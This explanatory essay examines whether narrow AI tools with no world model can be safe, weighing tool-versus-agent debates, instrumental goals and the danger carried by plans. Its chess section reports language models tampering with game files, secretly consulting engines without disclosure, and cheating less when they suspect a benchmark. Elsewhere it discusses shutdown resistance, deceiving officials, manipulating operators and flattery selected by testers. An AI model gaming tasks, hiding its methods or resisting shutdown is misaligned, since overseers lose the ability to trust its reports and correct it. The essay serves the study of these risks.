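# Can narrow AI tools without a model of the world be safe and useful?

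## What are a narrow tool, a world model and consequentialist reasoning?

A narrow AI tool is an AI system that answers one kind of question in one domain, for people or other programs to use. A domain is the limited set of objects and rules that the system learns from, such as chess positions, formal proofs or planetary orbits. Chess engines, route planners and programs that search for proofs are examples of narrow tools. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, have long disagreed about whether such tools can be both safe and useful. Some argue that a system with no representation of the outside world is safe because it cannot pursue goals there. Others reply that important work requires planning towards outcomes, so a system that cannot plan this way will be too weak to do it.

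Suppose engineers working on a fusion power plant have two AI systems. One solves the equation that describes how a hot plasma settles in a magnetic field. The engineers score it by putting its answer back into the equation and measuring how much the two sides differ. The other manages the whole project, and the engineers score it on whether the plant has a working reactor in ten years. The solver's correct answer stays correct even if nobody reads it, the company goes bankrupt, or someone switches the computer off a second later. The manager's score depends on planning officers, steel suppliers, the price of electricity and whether the manager keeps running.

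The solver has a domain-bound score, a measure of success that depends only on facts inside the domain. The manager's score depends on the external world, which is everything outside the domain, including people, the computer the system runs on and how people use its output. How a system produces its output is separate from how engineers score it, and much confusion about tools comes from conflating the two.

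### Choosing an output for its predicted results

Consequentialist reasoning means choosing an output because of a prediction that it will lead to a preferred outcome. The term in this sense comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a non-profit that studies risks from AI. His fullest definition is in *Consequentialist cognition*, a reference page on Arbital, a site he used to explain alignment. It says that a consequentialist reasoner must be able to forecast what would follow from each option, rank the forecast outcomes, and output the option whose outcome ranks highest. When the forecasts are uncertain, the system needs to give each outcome a number as well as a rank, so that it can weigh a likely modest result against an unlikely excellent one.

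In ethics, consequentialism is the theory that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. Yudkowsky's term "consequentialist reasoning" does not include that claim. A burglar who studies a guard's rounds before picking a night is a consequentialist reasoner in his sense, whether or not the burglary is right.

Chimpanzees have this ability too. *Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism* (Yudkowsky, 2007), an early use of the term, cites an experiment in which the experimenter locks food in a transparent box, locks the box's key in another transparent box, and continues this way through five boxes. A second chain of five boxes leads to nothing. The chimpanzee then chooses between the two starting keys. Chimpanzees can learn to choose correctly, which requires reasoning back from the food to the key.

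Under this definition, the outcomes a consequentialist considers can all lie within a narrow domain. A chess program that searches far ahead picks its move by the positions it expects to follow, given the opponent's likely replies, so Arbital counts it as a consequentialist over a narrow domain. The program forecasts only what happens on the board. A person can also foresee that a good move could win the game and then a tournament, and that the prize money could rent a car to drive to the supermarket for milk. Yudkowsky calls this human ability cross-domain consequentialism. Knowing that a system is consequentialist therefore tells us very little about its dangers unless we also know which outcomes it can forecast.

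Systems that pursue outcomes in the external world are a worry because they can acquire instrumental goals. An instrumental goal is something, such as money, computing power or not being shut down, that a system pursues because it helps with almost any final goal. If someone switches the reactor manager off in year two, it cannot finish the reactor in year ten. A manager that can forecast this has a reason to prevent it, even though nobody asked it to protect itself. Arbital attributes behaviour such as resisting shutdown, building further agents and deceiving programmers to some degree of consequentialism together with some grasp of the relevant domains. Both matter, because a chess program also has sub-goals, such as keeping its queen, but it cannot plan to prevent a power cut when it represents only positions on the board.

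### A formal version

Information theory gives a more exact way to say what makes a goal consequentialist. A goal counts as consequentialist when

*I*(early actions; goal | future states) ≤ ε

*I* is mutual information, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The vertical bar means "given that we already know", and ε is a small number. "Goal" can be read as whether the system has achieved its goal. The line then means that once we know the future states, the actions that led there give almost no further information about success. The mutual information equals *H*(goal | future states) − *H*(goal | early actions, future states), where *H* is uncertainty in bits.

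If the future state records only whether a working reactor stands on the site in year ten, anyone who visits the site then can tell whether the reactor manager succeeded. Ten years of the manager's emails would add no information, so both terms are zero and the goal passes. Suppose the goal is instead a working reactor obtained without bribes, and half of the histories that end in a reactor include a bribe. A visitor who sees the reactor then has one bit of uncertainty about whether the manager succeeded, which the emails would remove. This goal combines an outcome with a constraint on how the manager acts, as many ordinary goals do.

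Whether the solver's goal counts as consequentialist depends on which future state one picks. Suppose the future state is the external world a year later, without any trace of the answer. If the solver gets half its problems right and nothing outside shows which half, this future state leaves a full bit of uncertainty about whether the equation was satisfied, and the solver's output removes it. Satisfying the equation is therefore not a consequentialist goal about the external world. But suppose the early actions are the steps of the calculation and the future state is the finished answer in the solver's memory. The answer then determines whether the equation is satisfied and the steps add no information, so the same goal counts as consequentialist. Like the chess program, the solver can have a consequentialist goal inside its domain without having one about the outside world.

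The definition has two weaknesses. Even the no-bribes goal would qualify if the future state were detailed enough to include every bank record, so anyone who uses the definition has to say which later facts count. The definition also concerns only what success depends on, so a system can satisfy it without forecasting anything.

### Success without foresight

Yudkowsky calls such a process pseudoconsequentialist. It behaves as if it aimed at outcomes because past success shaped it, but it doesn't predict anything. Natural selection is the standard example. A squirrel that eats a nut today may have more offspring next year, because digesting the nut adds to the fat that helps it survive the winter and then find a mate. No squirrel can follow that chain, and natural selection has no mind to follow it. Squirrels whose genes made them eat nuts left more descendants. The behavior was shaped by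 its actual consequences over many generations, whereas a planner would choose it by forecasting those consequences. The difference shows when the environment changes. For example, when humans began to use birth control, their genes still reflected the old conditions, in which sex led to children.

Arbital's second example is a program that learns the video game Pong by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which reward strengthens the actions that preceded it. Such a program may simply repeat moves that won before, without predicting what will happen if the paddle moves up.

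Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) have since studied what trained Pong agents learn. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, they trained ordinary neural networks alongside agents that use a readable decision tree. The decision-tree agent positioned its paddle according to the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game's code makes the opponent track the ball, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation above 99%. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it playing, both kinds of agent fell to the level of random play, even though the ball was still visible. Agents trained without the opponent's position learned to play both versions, so the original agents could have learned to follow the ball.

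The networks may still be forecasting, since a system can forecast from a bad cue. But a policy that repeats past successes would be expected to collapse in this way, and the problem is not limited to Pong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on altered versions of 15 Atari games, most of them easier than the originals. In one, the player has to cross a road where all the cars have stopped. People who had practised only on the originals improved on 13 of the 15 games. The most robust neural-network agent lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15.

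The Pong result also shows how a training score can differ from what a system learns to pursue. The score rewarded winning points, but the agents learned to line up with the opponent. Delfosse and colleagues call this learned aim a side-goal, as distinct from the designers' target goal. When the two goals lead to the same behavior, a high score doesn't show which one the agents learned. The score can also reward the wrong behavior. In the game Kangaroo, the mother is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, and the trained agents tended to stay there and punch. The plasma solver's domain-bound score likewise shows only what the engineers reward, so they still have to find out what the trained system does with new problems.

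### What "no world model" can mean

A world model is an internal representation that a system can use to predict what will happen, including the effects of its own outputs. Many researchers use the term more loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous", with uses ranging from learned simulators to video generators. Zhu defines a world model as any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment and supports understanding, prediction or decision-making, even if it covers only part of the world.

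Zhu also separates passive models, which learn regularities from observation, from action-conditioned ones, which predict how the environment responds to an action. The distinction matters for tools because a system cannot choose outputs to produce effects it does not predict. A weather model, for example, can forecast tomorrow's rain without representing how its forecast affects umbrella sales.

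People who say that a narrow tool has no world model usually mean that it has only a domain model, which is a world model limited to the tool's domain. A chess program, for example, can predict what its moves will lead to on the board, but it has no variables for the room, the audience or its power supply.

The phrase can also describe a system whose broad scientific model covers atoms, materials and stars but leaves out people and the system itself. STEM AI, a proposed AI trained only on mathematics, science and engineering, would be an example. Such a system might represent how transistors work but not the particular computer it runs on.

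Or the system may have no explicit model. A Pong-playing program can map the screen straight to a paddle movement, with no separate part that predicts anything. It may still have an implicit model, though. Zhu points out that choosing actions well often requires a system to capture relevant facts about its environment implicitly, within the same machinery that picks the action.

An argument that one of these designs is safe may not apply to another. A chess program plans, but only within chess, and a player that only responds to stimuli may not plan even there. A system can also have a full world model, including people and its own hardware, but no goals. Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed, would explain and predict the world without having goals. Its safety would have to depend on that lack of goals, because its knowledge of the world would not be restricted.

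### The exchange of 2012

The argument over tools took its present shape when Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, did not recommend donating to Yudkowsky's institute. One of his objections was that the institute assumed advanced AI would be an agent maximising some quantity in the world. He observed that most software does not work like that. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user can follow it or ask for another.

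Karnofsky distinguished a tool from an agent by what each is instructed to do. Both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data. The tool then reports that action, with its likely effects and the alternatives, while the agent carries it out. Programmers can separate calculating an action from carrying it out in nearly all existing software, and he saw no reason they could not do so in far more capable systems. He also distinguished his tool from an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. The oracles he had read about were agents confined in a box, or agents carefully designed to want to be helpful. A tool might misread a question, but it would have no motive to deceive because it would not want anything.

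Karnofsky proposed a general intelligence that runs in tool mode, not a narrow tool. Google Maps makes it easy to confuse being narrow with being a tool, because it is both. In the fusion example, his tool could work out the manager's entire ten-year plan, as long as it displayed the plan and stopped.

Yudkowsky replied the same year. A later paper, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, credits Karnofsky with introducing the distinction and lists among Yudkowsky's points that tool AI is "nontrivial" and not obviously how general AI should or will develop. He saw a difficulty in the reporting step. "Show the user the consequences" is easy to say in English, but a programmer must specify what to compute, perhaps which explanation would bring the user's beliefs closest to the facts. A program that computes this has a model of the user and chooses its words for their predicted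 effect on a person. By Yudkowsky's definition, that is already consequentialist reasoning about the external world. The objection is much weaker against a solver that prints a column of numbers.

Yudkowsky also disputed that software naturally takes the form of advice. Cars adjust their fuel mixture without asking the driver, and trading programs place orders in microseconds, because waiting for a person's approval is too slow or adds too little. He allowed that a planner that only advises might be the best design, but said this was not obvious. He thought that judging it would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent.

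## Why would a system that knows only its domain leave the rest of the world alone?

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were arguing about a general intelligence that gives advice. The case for a narrow tool rests on something else, namely what training rewards. It has four steps:

1. A system can plan to seize or avoid something only if it represents that thing. To resist shutdown, for example, it needs some internal stand-in for the off switch or for the person who might press it.
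2. A domain-bound score gives no credit for effects outside the domain.
3. Representing the outside world uses computation that the system could have spent on the domain, so a system that does it scores slightly worse.
4. Training therefore selects against such representations, and a system without them cannot form instrumental goals about the outside world.

The third step depends on how neural networks learn. Most learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, in whatever direction improves the score. Suppose a few weights in a chess network happen to compute something about the power supply. If the result never affects a move, adjusting those weights doesn't change the score, so gradient descent doesn't develop them. If the result does affect moves, it makes them worse on average, because information about the power supply doesn't help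 choose good moves. Gradient descent then weakens the result's influence.

In the notation of mutual information, chess satisfies

*I*(best move; external world | position) = 0

Once we know the position on the board, no fact about the outside world helps us work out which move is best. A domain with this property is closed. The fusion engineers' equation is closed in the same way once we know the magnet currents and the plasma pressure.

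When computation is plentiful, the computational burden in the third step becomes negligible. The argument then depends on the system getting no reward for representing the outside world. Such representations could still appear by accident, but they are unlikely to form a working model of a computer, its switch and the person beside it.

### The debate between simon and Gillen

In 2024 two alignment researchers, Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett, argued that AI systems able to do science on the scale of the Manhattan Project would probably pursue goals nobody wanted, with catastrophic results. A commenter called simon objected that a chess program can optimise hard within its game without resisting shutdown, and that scientific research could work the same way. Developers could reward an AI for theories that meet some standard of scientific quality, regardless of what anyone later does with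 them. In simon's example, an AI that designs a fusion rocket from general principles probably isn't dangerous, but one that can build the rocket is, unless someone takes special precautions.

Barnett replied that even an AI trained only on mathematics could have goals beyond mathematics. He pointed out that people who discovered they were living in a simulation could easily want to stop the simulators from switching it off. He thought chess programs had no goals about the real world because they were "too dumb".

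simon disagreed most sharply on this point. If gradient descent trains a network solely to play chess well, simon argued, the network will not consider anything outside the game, no matter how many weights or how much computing power it has. One apparent exception is a network that could tamper with its own training, perhaps by changing the recorded results of its games, and so score very well. But it would first need a model of the computer it runs on, and simon expected training to remove the early stages of that model because they would use resources without improving the network's score.

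The simulation analogy is a weak answer to simon's reply. People can wonder about hidden simulators because they grew up in a world where reasoning about hidden causes and other minds is useful, whereas a chess network was not trained in such a world. But simon's reply assumes that the early stages bring no reward, which is plausible in chess but less so in a domain whose data contain traces of the outside world. The reply also covers only networks that represent what they exploit, and some searches have exploited flaws in hardware or simulators without representing them.

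Barnett's other objections were about science. Experiments require contact with the world, and he doubted that current simulations were good enough to design a fusion rocket without experiments. People would also have to judge whether the research was convincing and helped their projects, and an AI that scores well with such judges has to represent what they want. Even mathematics textbooks contain information about the world, since people write them and fill them with everyday examples.

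An AI that automated all of science would have to act in the world to run experiments, simon conceded, and would be dangerous. But this did not rule out an assistant that only thinks up theories. Nor did simon accept that knowing about the world leads to having goals in it. In simon's view, an AI rewarded for good scientific outputs, by criteria that ignore the effects of those outputs, should learn to produce good outputs. A fusion design might lead someone to build a reactor, but training would not have selected the design for that result.

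Gillen accepted the argument for chess and formal proof, where designers can define a solution exactly without mentioning the future, but he did not think the most useful tasks were like that. A rocket designer has to avoid a shape that will fail because of a weakness in the manufactured metal, and whether it fails is a fact about the future. For curing a type of cancer, designers can define success only by real-world outcomes, such as a patient who is alive and healthy. Gillen allowed that another definition might exist, but said the designers don't know it.

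They also disagreed about which method training would find. Choosing outputs by their effects on the future is a complicated way to solve a problem, simon argued, so training should find something simpler where the problem allows it. Gillen thought saving computation mattered much less than whether the AI could cope with new obstacles, and he believed that coping with them would require outcome-seeking.

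Gillen's cancer example is convincing for the whole task but not for every part of it. One part might be predicting how tightly a molecule binds to a protein in a tumour. Developers can score a program's predictions against measurements that a laboratory made last year. Those measurements are facts about the real world, but the program's outputs can't change them, so it can't raise its score by influencing anyone. Gillen could rightly answer that a list of binding strengths is a long way from a cure, so the remaining disagreement is about how much of a valuable task can be divided into parts like this.

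Gillen and Barnett's examples of large-scale science included proving Fermat's Last Theorem. AI systems proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, and as far as outsiders can tell, they didn't attempt anything like a takeover. This fits simon's view, but it is weak evidence against Gillen, who had already accepted that formal proof was a special case.

### How the conditions can fail

The argument holds only if the system's score doesn't depend on how its outputs affect the world. Suppose a chess website rewards its program when customers come back for another game. The program still receives only the board as input and plays only legal moves. But a move that lets a weak player win narrowly may now score higher than the strongest move, so the best choice depends on the customer as well as the position. The mutual information between the best choice and the customer is no longer zero. Gradient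 descent will favor using any clue about the customer that the program can extract from the game, such as how often they blunder or how they respond to losing a queen.

Rewarding a system for using fewer computing resources can also make its score depend on the outside world. If the fusion engineers reward their solver for finishing quickly, its score depends partly on the computer running it. Another participant in the 2024 discussion raised this problem, but expected it to influence the system far less than the task itself and not to matter until AI was extremely powerful.

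Training data about the system itself can undermine the argument even when the score is sound. Suppose the engineers train the solver on an archive of old runs that includes the computer's log files, which show that a technician stops any run still going at six in the evening. A solver that learns this pattern can give a rough answer at five to six instead of no answer, which improves its average accuracy. It now represents something close to its own off switch, because doing so improved its answers about plasma. It doesn't yet have a plan to keep the technician away, and simon would stress the difference. But the first step of the argument no longer provides protection, so the engineers have to rely on the solver having no way to affect the technician and no reward for trying.

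The last condition, which comes from an exception simon raised, is that the system doesn't modify itself. Suppose an AI can rewrite its own code and has many slight tendencies, one of which favours some outcome in the real world. The AI then has a reason to preserve and strengthen that tendency, because later versions that share it will help bring the outcome about. The AI has no such reason to keep a tendency that concerns only plasma equations, so it may overwrite it. For example, if the engineers let the solver write its own successor, a faint preference for more computing time could grow over many versions even though the equation never changes. Ordinary training doesn't have this problem, because gradient descent changes the weights regardless of the network's preferences.

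### What a harmful policy requires

Alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong asked what an algorithm would need in order to do harm. His *AI: requirements for pernicious policies* responds to researcher Eric Drexler's proposal to divide AI systems into problem solvers such as calculators, advisors such as route planners, and actors that operate on their own. Armstrong thought these categories did not settle which systems were safe. He defined a pernicious policy as one that scores highly on the system's objective but is not at all what people intended. He then asked whether such policies exist, whether the AI can find and test them, and whether it would choose to carry them out.

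Harmful policies exist for almost any system. Even a calculator could, in principle, display a series of messages that manipulated its user. Far more harmful policies are available to an AI that controls a nuclear arsenal than to one that can only give advice. Whether an AI can find them depends mainly on the power and breadth of its search. A calculator's program is too simple to find anything dangerous, and the plasma solver searches only through plasma shapes.

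Armstrong focuses mainly on whether an AI can test which policies score well. An AI has no reason to prefer a harmful policy unless it can establish that the policy scores well. It could learn this by interacting with people repeatedly. A translation program that people reward for accuracy could end up manipulating them, because the reward depends on their whole psychology even though the objective looks simple. Armstrong suggests resetting such a system periodically or rewarding it by more objective criteria.

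An AI can also test a policy on a detailed internal copy of the world. This matters for an AI that Gillen and simon discussed, which would design a rocket for an imaginary world that resembles ours just enough for the design to work. Its goals would be only about the imaginary world. But if that world has officials who might block construction, the highest-scoring plan may include a way to get round them, and a plan that deceives simulated officials may also deceive real ones. For this reason, simon suggested leaving detailed political risks out of a fusion simulation.

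Human developers can do the testing without meaning to. If a company builds a hundred versions of a tool and keeps the ones its staff like best, it may keep one that flatters the staff, even though no version represents the staff. That tool is pseudoconsequentialist in the earlier sense. The four-step argument doesn't cover this case because it rests on the assumption that a system must represent something before it can act as if it were pursuing it. Armstrong expected the problem mainly where developers compare many designs and rely on human judgement.

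He concluded that a calculator is almost certainly safe because it combines a simple objective, a program without holes, and no ability to find or test harmful policies. Being a "solver" would not be enough to make it safe. He also warned against treating a system as probably dangerous just because nobody can show it is certainly safe.

### Chess engines and reasoning models

Chess lets us compare systems that have only a domain model with systems that know about much more. Dedicated engines such as Stockfish have played better than any human for decades. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) describes their world as "reduced" and "abstracted", a logic puzzle with none of the human side of the sport. *Chess bots do not have goals*, an essay defending much the same view as simon's, points out that a chess program doesn't look for more games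 to win or try to frustrate a human opponent. If the opponent makes an illegal move, the program doesn't protest or cheat in return.

This record is evidence against Barnett's suggestion that chess programs lack goals outside chess only because they are not clever enough, at least if cleverness means skill at chess. But it doesn't test simon's claim about unlimited size. One participant in the discussion of *Chess bots do not have goals* cites an estimate that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had about 8 million weights, which may be too few to hold a complex model of the world.

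General-purpose models behave differently when asked to win at chess. In early 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, told seven language models, which learn from huge amounts of human text, to beat Stockfish. The newest were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they act. Popular Science's *AI tries to cheat at chess when it's losing* describes hundreds of games in which the researchers gave each model a scratchpad to follow its reasoning. The models could also access the software running the game.

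According to Time, OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 tried to tamper with their chess games without any suggestion from the researchers, while the slightly older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after prompting. TechSpot reports that o1-preview tried in 37% of its games and R1 in 11%. In one game, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly", and then changed the stored position so that Stockfish resigned. Such attempts usually failed, and López notes in *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* that only o1-preview won by breaking the rules, in 6% of its games.

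The models could not beat their opponent by playing well, and their instructions may not have made clear what was allowed. Later experiments show how much the wording of the instructions matters. In September 2026 Dean Valentine published a similar test in which an agent, a model that can use tools on a computer, plays a strong opponent while another chess engine is available on the same machine. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test and found that GPT-6 Astra consulted the engine in 90% of games and Claude Fable 5.1 in 30%. The original prompt said that the test measured the ability to beat the best chess algorithms. When the researchers changed one sentence to refer to playing "with other players", the rates fell to 15% and zero, with 20 games in each condition.

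Hoang (2026) also repeated Valentine's test in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*. Astra used the engine in all 20 games, won 19, and never disclosed the help in its final message. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" as what one can work out by one's own thinking. Astra played five more games without using the engine and lost them.

Ambiguous instructions don't fully explain this behaviour. Phan and colleagues also built their own chess and Go tasks, in which agents start from a favourable position against another model and can find a way to consult an engine. Grok 4.7 tried to use the engine in every game and GPT-6 Astra in 25%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro never did. So a model that can represent the computer system around the game doesn't always exploit it. On a matched set of other tasks, the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted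 opportunities than three newer models and were less likely to use those they found. In Armstrong's terms, the newer models were both better at finding harmful policies and more likely to carry them out.

Whether these models were cheating or had misunderstood the rules matters less to the closed-domain argument than the fact that they treated the computer as a means of winning. They also responded to what the prompt implied about the people testing them. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a similar sensitivity outside chess. Adding one line that described the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. Stockfish has no input through which such a line could affect it.

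Stockfish differs from a language model in both what it learned and what it can do, so it is harder to tell which difference confines it to chess. A staff member at Yudkowsky's institute, replying to *Chess bots do not have goals*, argued that chess programs are safe because they have so few possible outputs, not because they lack goals. A move takes a piece from one of 64 squares to another, so there are at most 4,096 combinations of squares, and a person could check that none of them is dangerous. The essayist replied that narrow training matters more, and that even a language model trained to play chess would not acquire a desire to win.

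The two explanations overlap. Suppose developers trained a chess-only network by trial and error, scoring it on whether it won, but also let it send commands to the computer that stores the game. A random command might eventually alter the position and produce a win, and training would reinforce it. The score would then no longer depend only on chess, even though the developers had not changed how they calculated it. The domain is closed partly because the network can only make legal moves.

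## Does the danger lie in the planner or in the plan?

A person could check that none of the 4,096 possible chess moves is dangerous, but nobody could check every possible plan for building a reactor. Yudkowsky argues that a plan good enough to change the world is dangerous whatever kind of system produces it. If he is right, taking away a planner's goals does little to make its plans safe.

Yudkowsky developed the argument in September 2021, in a written conversation with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher. Nate Soares, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, moderated it. They discussed the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes what the eyes see. It can recognise a mouse without working out what will follow from recognising it. Ngo asked why a planning system couldn't work the same way, picking out good plans and writing them down for people to read.

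Yudkowsky replied by asking how the system would choose which plans to write down. Unlike the statement "There is a mouse", which is correct if there is a mouse, a plan is good only if following it leads to the intended outcome, so whatever picks out good plans has to sort actions by their consequences. He calls a plan "a path through time", and he compared a planning system that does no consequentialist work to "nonwet water".

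### The time machine

To separate this claim from any claim about minds, Yudkowsky imagined a malfunctioning time machine that emits only outputs that will lead to more paperclips. The machine has no beliefs or desires and makes no forecasts. But if its builders would switch it off when they saw too many paperclips, an output that leads to their deaths may lead to more paperclips, in which case the machine will emit it. He called it "a fact about reality, not a fact about paperclip maximizers" that killing the builders would produce more paperclips.

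The time machine isn't a consequentialist reasoner by Arbital's definition, because it doesn't forecast, but Yudkowsky applies the word "consequentialist" to the work, whatever does it. Soares summed this up as "The consequentialism is in the plan, not the cognition" and gave an example. Suppose a plan for founding a company would make almost anyone who followed it rich, whatever their competitors did. It would have to include ways of noticing new rivals and responding to them, perhaps by finding their psychological weak points. The methods that keep the plan on target would work just as well for a different goal. They may also work against someone who tries to stop the plan halfway, because a plan that can handle obstacles in general will tend to handle that person too.

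The time machine is a good answer to anyone who thinks a system is safe because it wants nothing. It is a weaker answer to simon, whose argument was about what a system represents. Yudkowsky defines the machine so that its outputs depend on everything that follows from them, including what the builders do. A real planner can rank plans only by the consequences it works out. Two scores help to show the difference:

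*execution score* = how good the outcome is if people carry out the plan

*display score* = how good the outcome is once people have seen the plan

The time machine maximises the display score. Suppose the fusion engineers instead have a planner that maximises the execution score, which assumes that they follow the plan. A plan then gains nothing by manipulating its readers, for example by frightening them into buying the planner more computers. But it can still gain by manipulating other people. The highest-scoring plan could have a fortieth step that deceives a planning officer, if the deception would help to get the reactor built.

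Training can bring the display score back. If engineers train the planner by approving some plans and rejecting others, they favour plans that win approval, which is an outcome of showing people the plan. Yudkowsky made this point first, then set it aside, arguing that even if developers avoided the problem and got exactly the plans they asked for, those plans would still be paths to outcomes.

### The hypothetical planner

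Ngo then proposed a planner that takes a situation and a goal and returns a plan leading from one to the other. The situation can be one that nobody is in. With the fusion engineers, the example runs like this:

1. The engineers describe an imaginary country, with its own steel suppliers, power grid and planning office, and ask how to get a reactor running there in ten years.
2. The planner works out which actions would lead to a running reactor in that country, and prints them. Nobody can follow the plan, because the country doesn't exist.
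3. The engineers replace the description with one of their own country. They change nothing inside the planner.
4. The planner prints a plan that would work on the real suppliers and the real planning office.

The planner didn't acquire any desire between the second step and the fourth. Yudkowsky concluded that the danger came from "the structure of planning", and that people who felt safe with the first plan but uneasy about the second had wrongly thought it came from the planner caring about the real world.

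He conceded that a planner considering only imaginary situations was a coherent idea and might be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous", because it would not be optimising our own universe. He had two reservations besides the change of input. First, training a system on imaginary situations might not produce one that cares only about them, just as natural selection for having descendants didn't produce animals that explicitly aim at having them. Second, an output that would kill or mentally corrupt the operators in an imaginary situation might do the same to the real operators who read it.

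Ngo's later summary distinguishes between doing consequentialist reasoning and being a consequentialist. The hypothetical planner reasons about how to reach a goal, but it doesn't choose what to print in order to reach a goal of its own. Switching the planner off after it has printed a complete plan doesn't make the plan worse, so the execution score gives no advantage to plans that keep the planner running. The reactor manager, however, had a reason to prevent its own shutdown.

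### From a description to an action

Soares expected some readers to object that the hypothetical planner only describes plans that would work, while the system people fear carries them out. Yudkowsky agreed that the difference was real but thought it small, because the planner is "only one line of outer shell command away" from the feared system. Later that month, in comments on a document in which Ngo set out his views, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI that produces plans without implementing them becomes an agent when someone adds a switch that routes its outputs to a motor.

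The switch shows that the two systems can share nearly all their machinery. But until somebody adds it, the plan can't affect the world unless a person acts on it, as Karnofsky wanted in 2012. How much protection this gives depends on whether the person understands the plan. Yudkowsky's example was an AI that designs microscopic machines and outputs DNA sequences for a laboratory to turn into proteins. He saw no obvious difference in safety between the AI sending the sequences straight to the laboratory and a person retyping them into an email.

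Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that a plan the AI only states can cause extinction only if it is so complicated that the people carrying it out don't realise where it leads. He thought this might keep such systems safe up to the level of intelligence that people would need from them. In a discussion with Shah in November 2021, Yudkowsky replied that having the AI only state plans was no significant improvement if people could save the world with those plans. If the plans were too weak for that, he said, the AI was strategically no different from a rock. His example of a plan that nobody could check was megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms.

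These examples suggest that Shah is right about some plans and Yudkowsky about others. An engineer who reads "bribe the planning officer" in a construction schedule can stop at that step, but one who retypes a DNA sequence learns almost nothing about what the sequence will do.

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a LessWrong post by Raemon, describes a further difficulty with choosing among many plans, in a dialogue with the researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth's character argues that most possible plans for curing cancer don't work. He says that those that do mostly involve acquiring resources and power, and that far more ways of doing this harm people than don't. On this view, someone who asks an AI for a hundred plans shouldn't expect half of them to be reasonable.

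Commenters on the post argued over how well a careful reader could sort such plans. Suppose a reader wrongly approves one harmful plan in a million. If harmful plans outnumber good ones by 100 to one, the reader approves about 10,000 good plans for every harmful one. If they outnumber good ones by 10<sup>50</sup> to one, the same reader approves about 10<sup>44</sup> harmful plans for every good one. Further checks reduce the error, but they help less if they share blind spots. Nobody knows the real ratio, and the calculation assumes the planner draws plans at random. One commenter expected that developers could train a planner towards good plans by having people say which plans are better, even if fully acceptable ones were rare at first.

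### Plans that need the planner

Soares raised a different problem in a reply to the same post. Some tasks are too unpredictable for anyone to write out the whole plan in advance. A biologist, for instance, chooses the next experiment after seeing the last result, so a complete plan would need a branch for every possible result. When someone asks an AI for a plan for such a task, Soares wrote, it can find no plan, run out of time and memory, return a plan that involves running some other reasoning system, or ask for fresh observations and suggest one small step at a time. The first two responses are useless. The third requires people to make the other reasoning system safe, and the fourth requires them to make the AI itself safe.

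Soares thought that even chess was too unpredictable for a complete plan. Other commenters tested this by asking whether a superintelligence could write a book that would let a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen, the strongest player of his generation. If each of 40 moves has a 98% chance of going as predicted, there is only a 45% chance that all of them will. One commenter searched records of real games for an opening with predictable moves, and the best line found had a 20% chance of going as planned for six moves. The commenter who had proposed the book conceded that memorised lines wouldn't work.

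This makes Ngo's distinction less reassuring. If the reactor project needs new advice whenever a supplier fails or a court intervenes, its success again depends on the planner still running in year ten. A planner that scores plans by whether the reactor works may then favour plans that protect the planner from shutdown, even though it only gives advice. Soares allowed that some valuable tasks might not raise this problem. For example, he thought people could plausibly find cures for cancer through an enormous amount of fast trial and error.

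### Manipulation and short plans

Ngo granted that there was no fundamental difference between the part of a plan that solves the problem and the part that works against the people carrying it out. But he thought the first part could be much larger than the second, and that developers could perhaps train a planner to spend 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating people.

Yudkowsky answered that a system that designs microscopic machines and spends 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators is lethal. To be safe, he argued, it would have to spend so little time on this that it never finished the thought. He also doubted that an AI's internals would divide neatly into a part people consider good and a part they consider bad. In his time machine example, making paperclips and deceiving people nearby aren't separated, since both are just outputs that lead to paperclips.

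His answer on the 1% is convincing for the planner Ngo described, because a very capable system can do a lot with 1% of its effort. But the plasma solver is a narrow tool that spends no effort on manipulation, because it has no representation of a person. Ngo came closer to this case when he asked how much extra reward an AI that designs microscopic machines would get from starting to model people, compared with getting better at design. simon's argument depends on the same comparison, and the solver would get no extra reward from modeling people.

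Yudkowsky replied that humans evolved abilities for making stone handaxes and outwitting each other, and that those abilities turned out to be enough for nuclear engineering. He expected AI training to produce general abilities in a similar way, just as training a system to drive red cars would also teach it to drive blue ones. This prediction about training doesn't follow from the claim that plans are paths to outcomes. Someone can accept the argument about the time machine and still expect a system trained on plasma to learn only about plasma.

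Ngo also suggested that an AI could output only a short, high-level description of a plan, which would leave less room for harmful details. Yudkowsky said he could easily build a safe system of this kind, a one-line program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" He argued that the danger lies in the work needed to find the plan. If a short plan would change the world and people couldn't think of it themselves, the AI must have understood many complicated things to find it.

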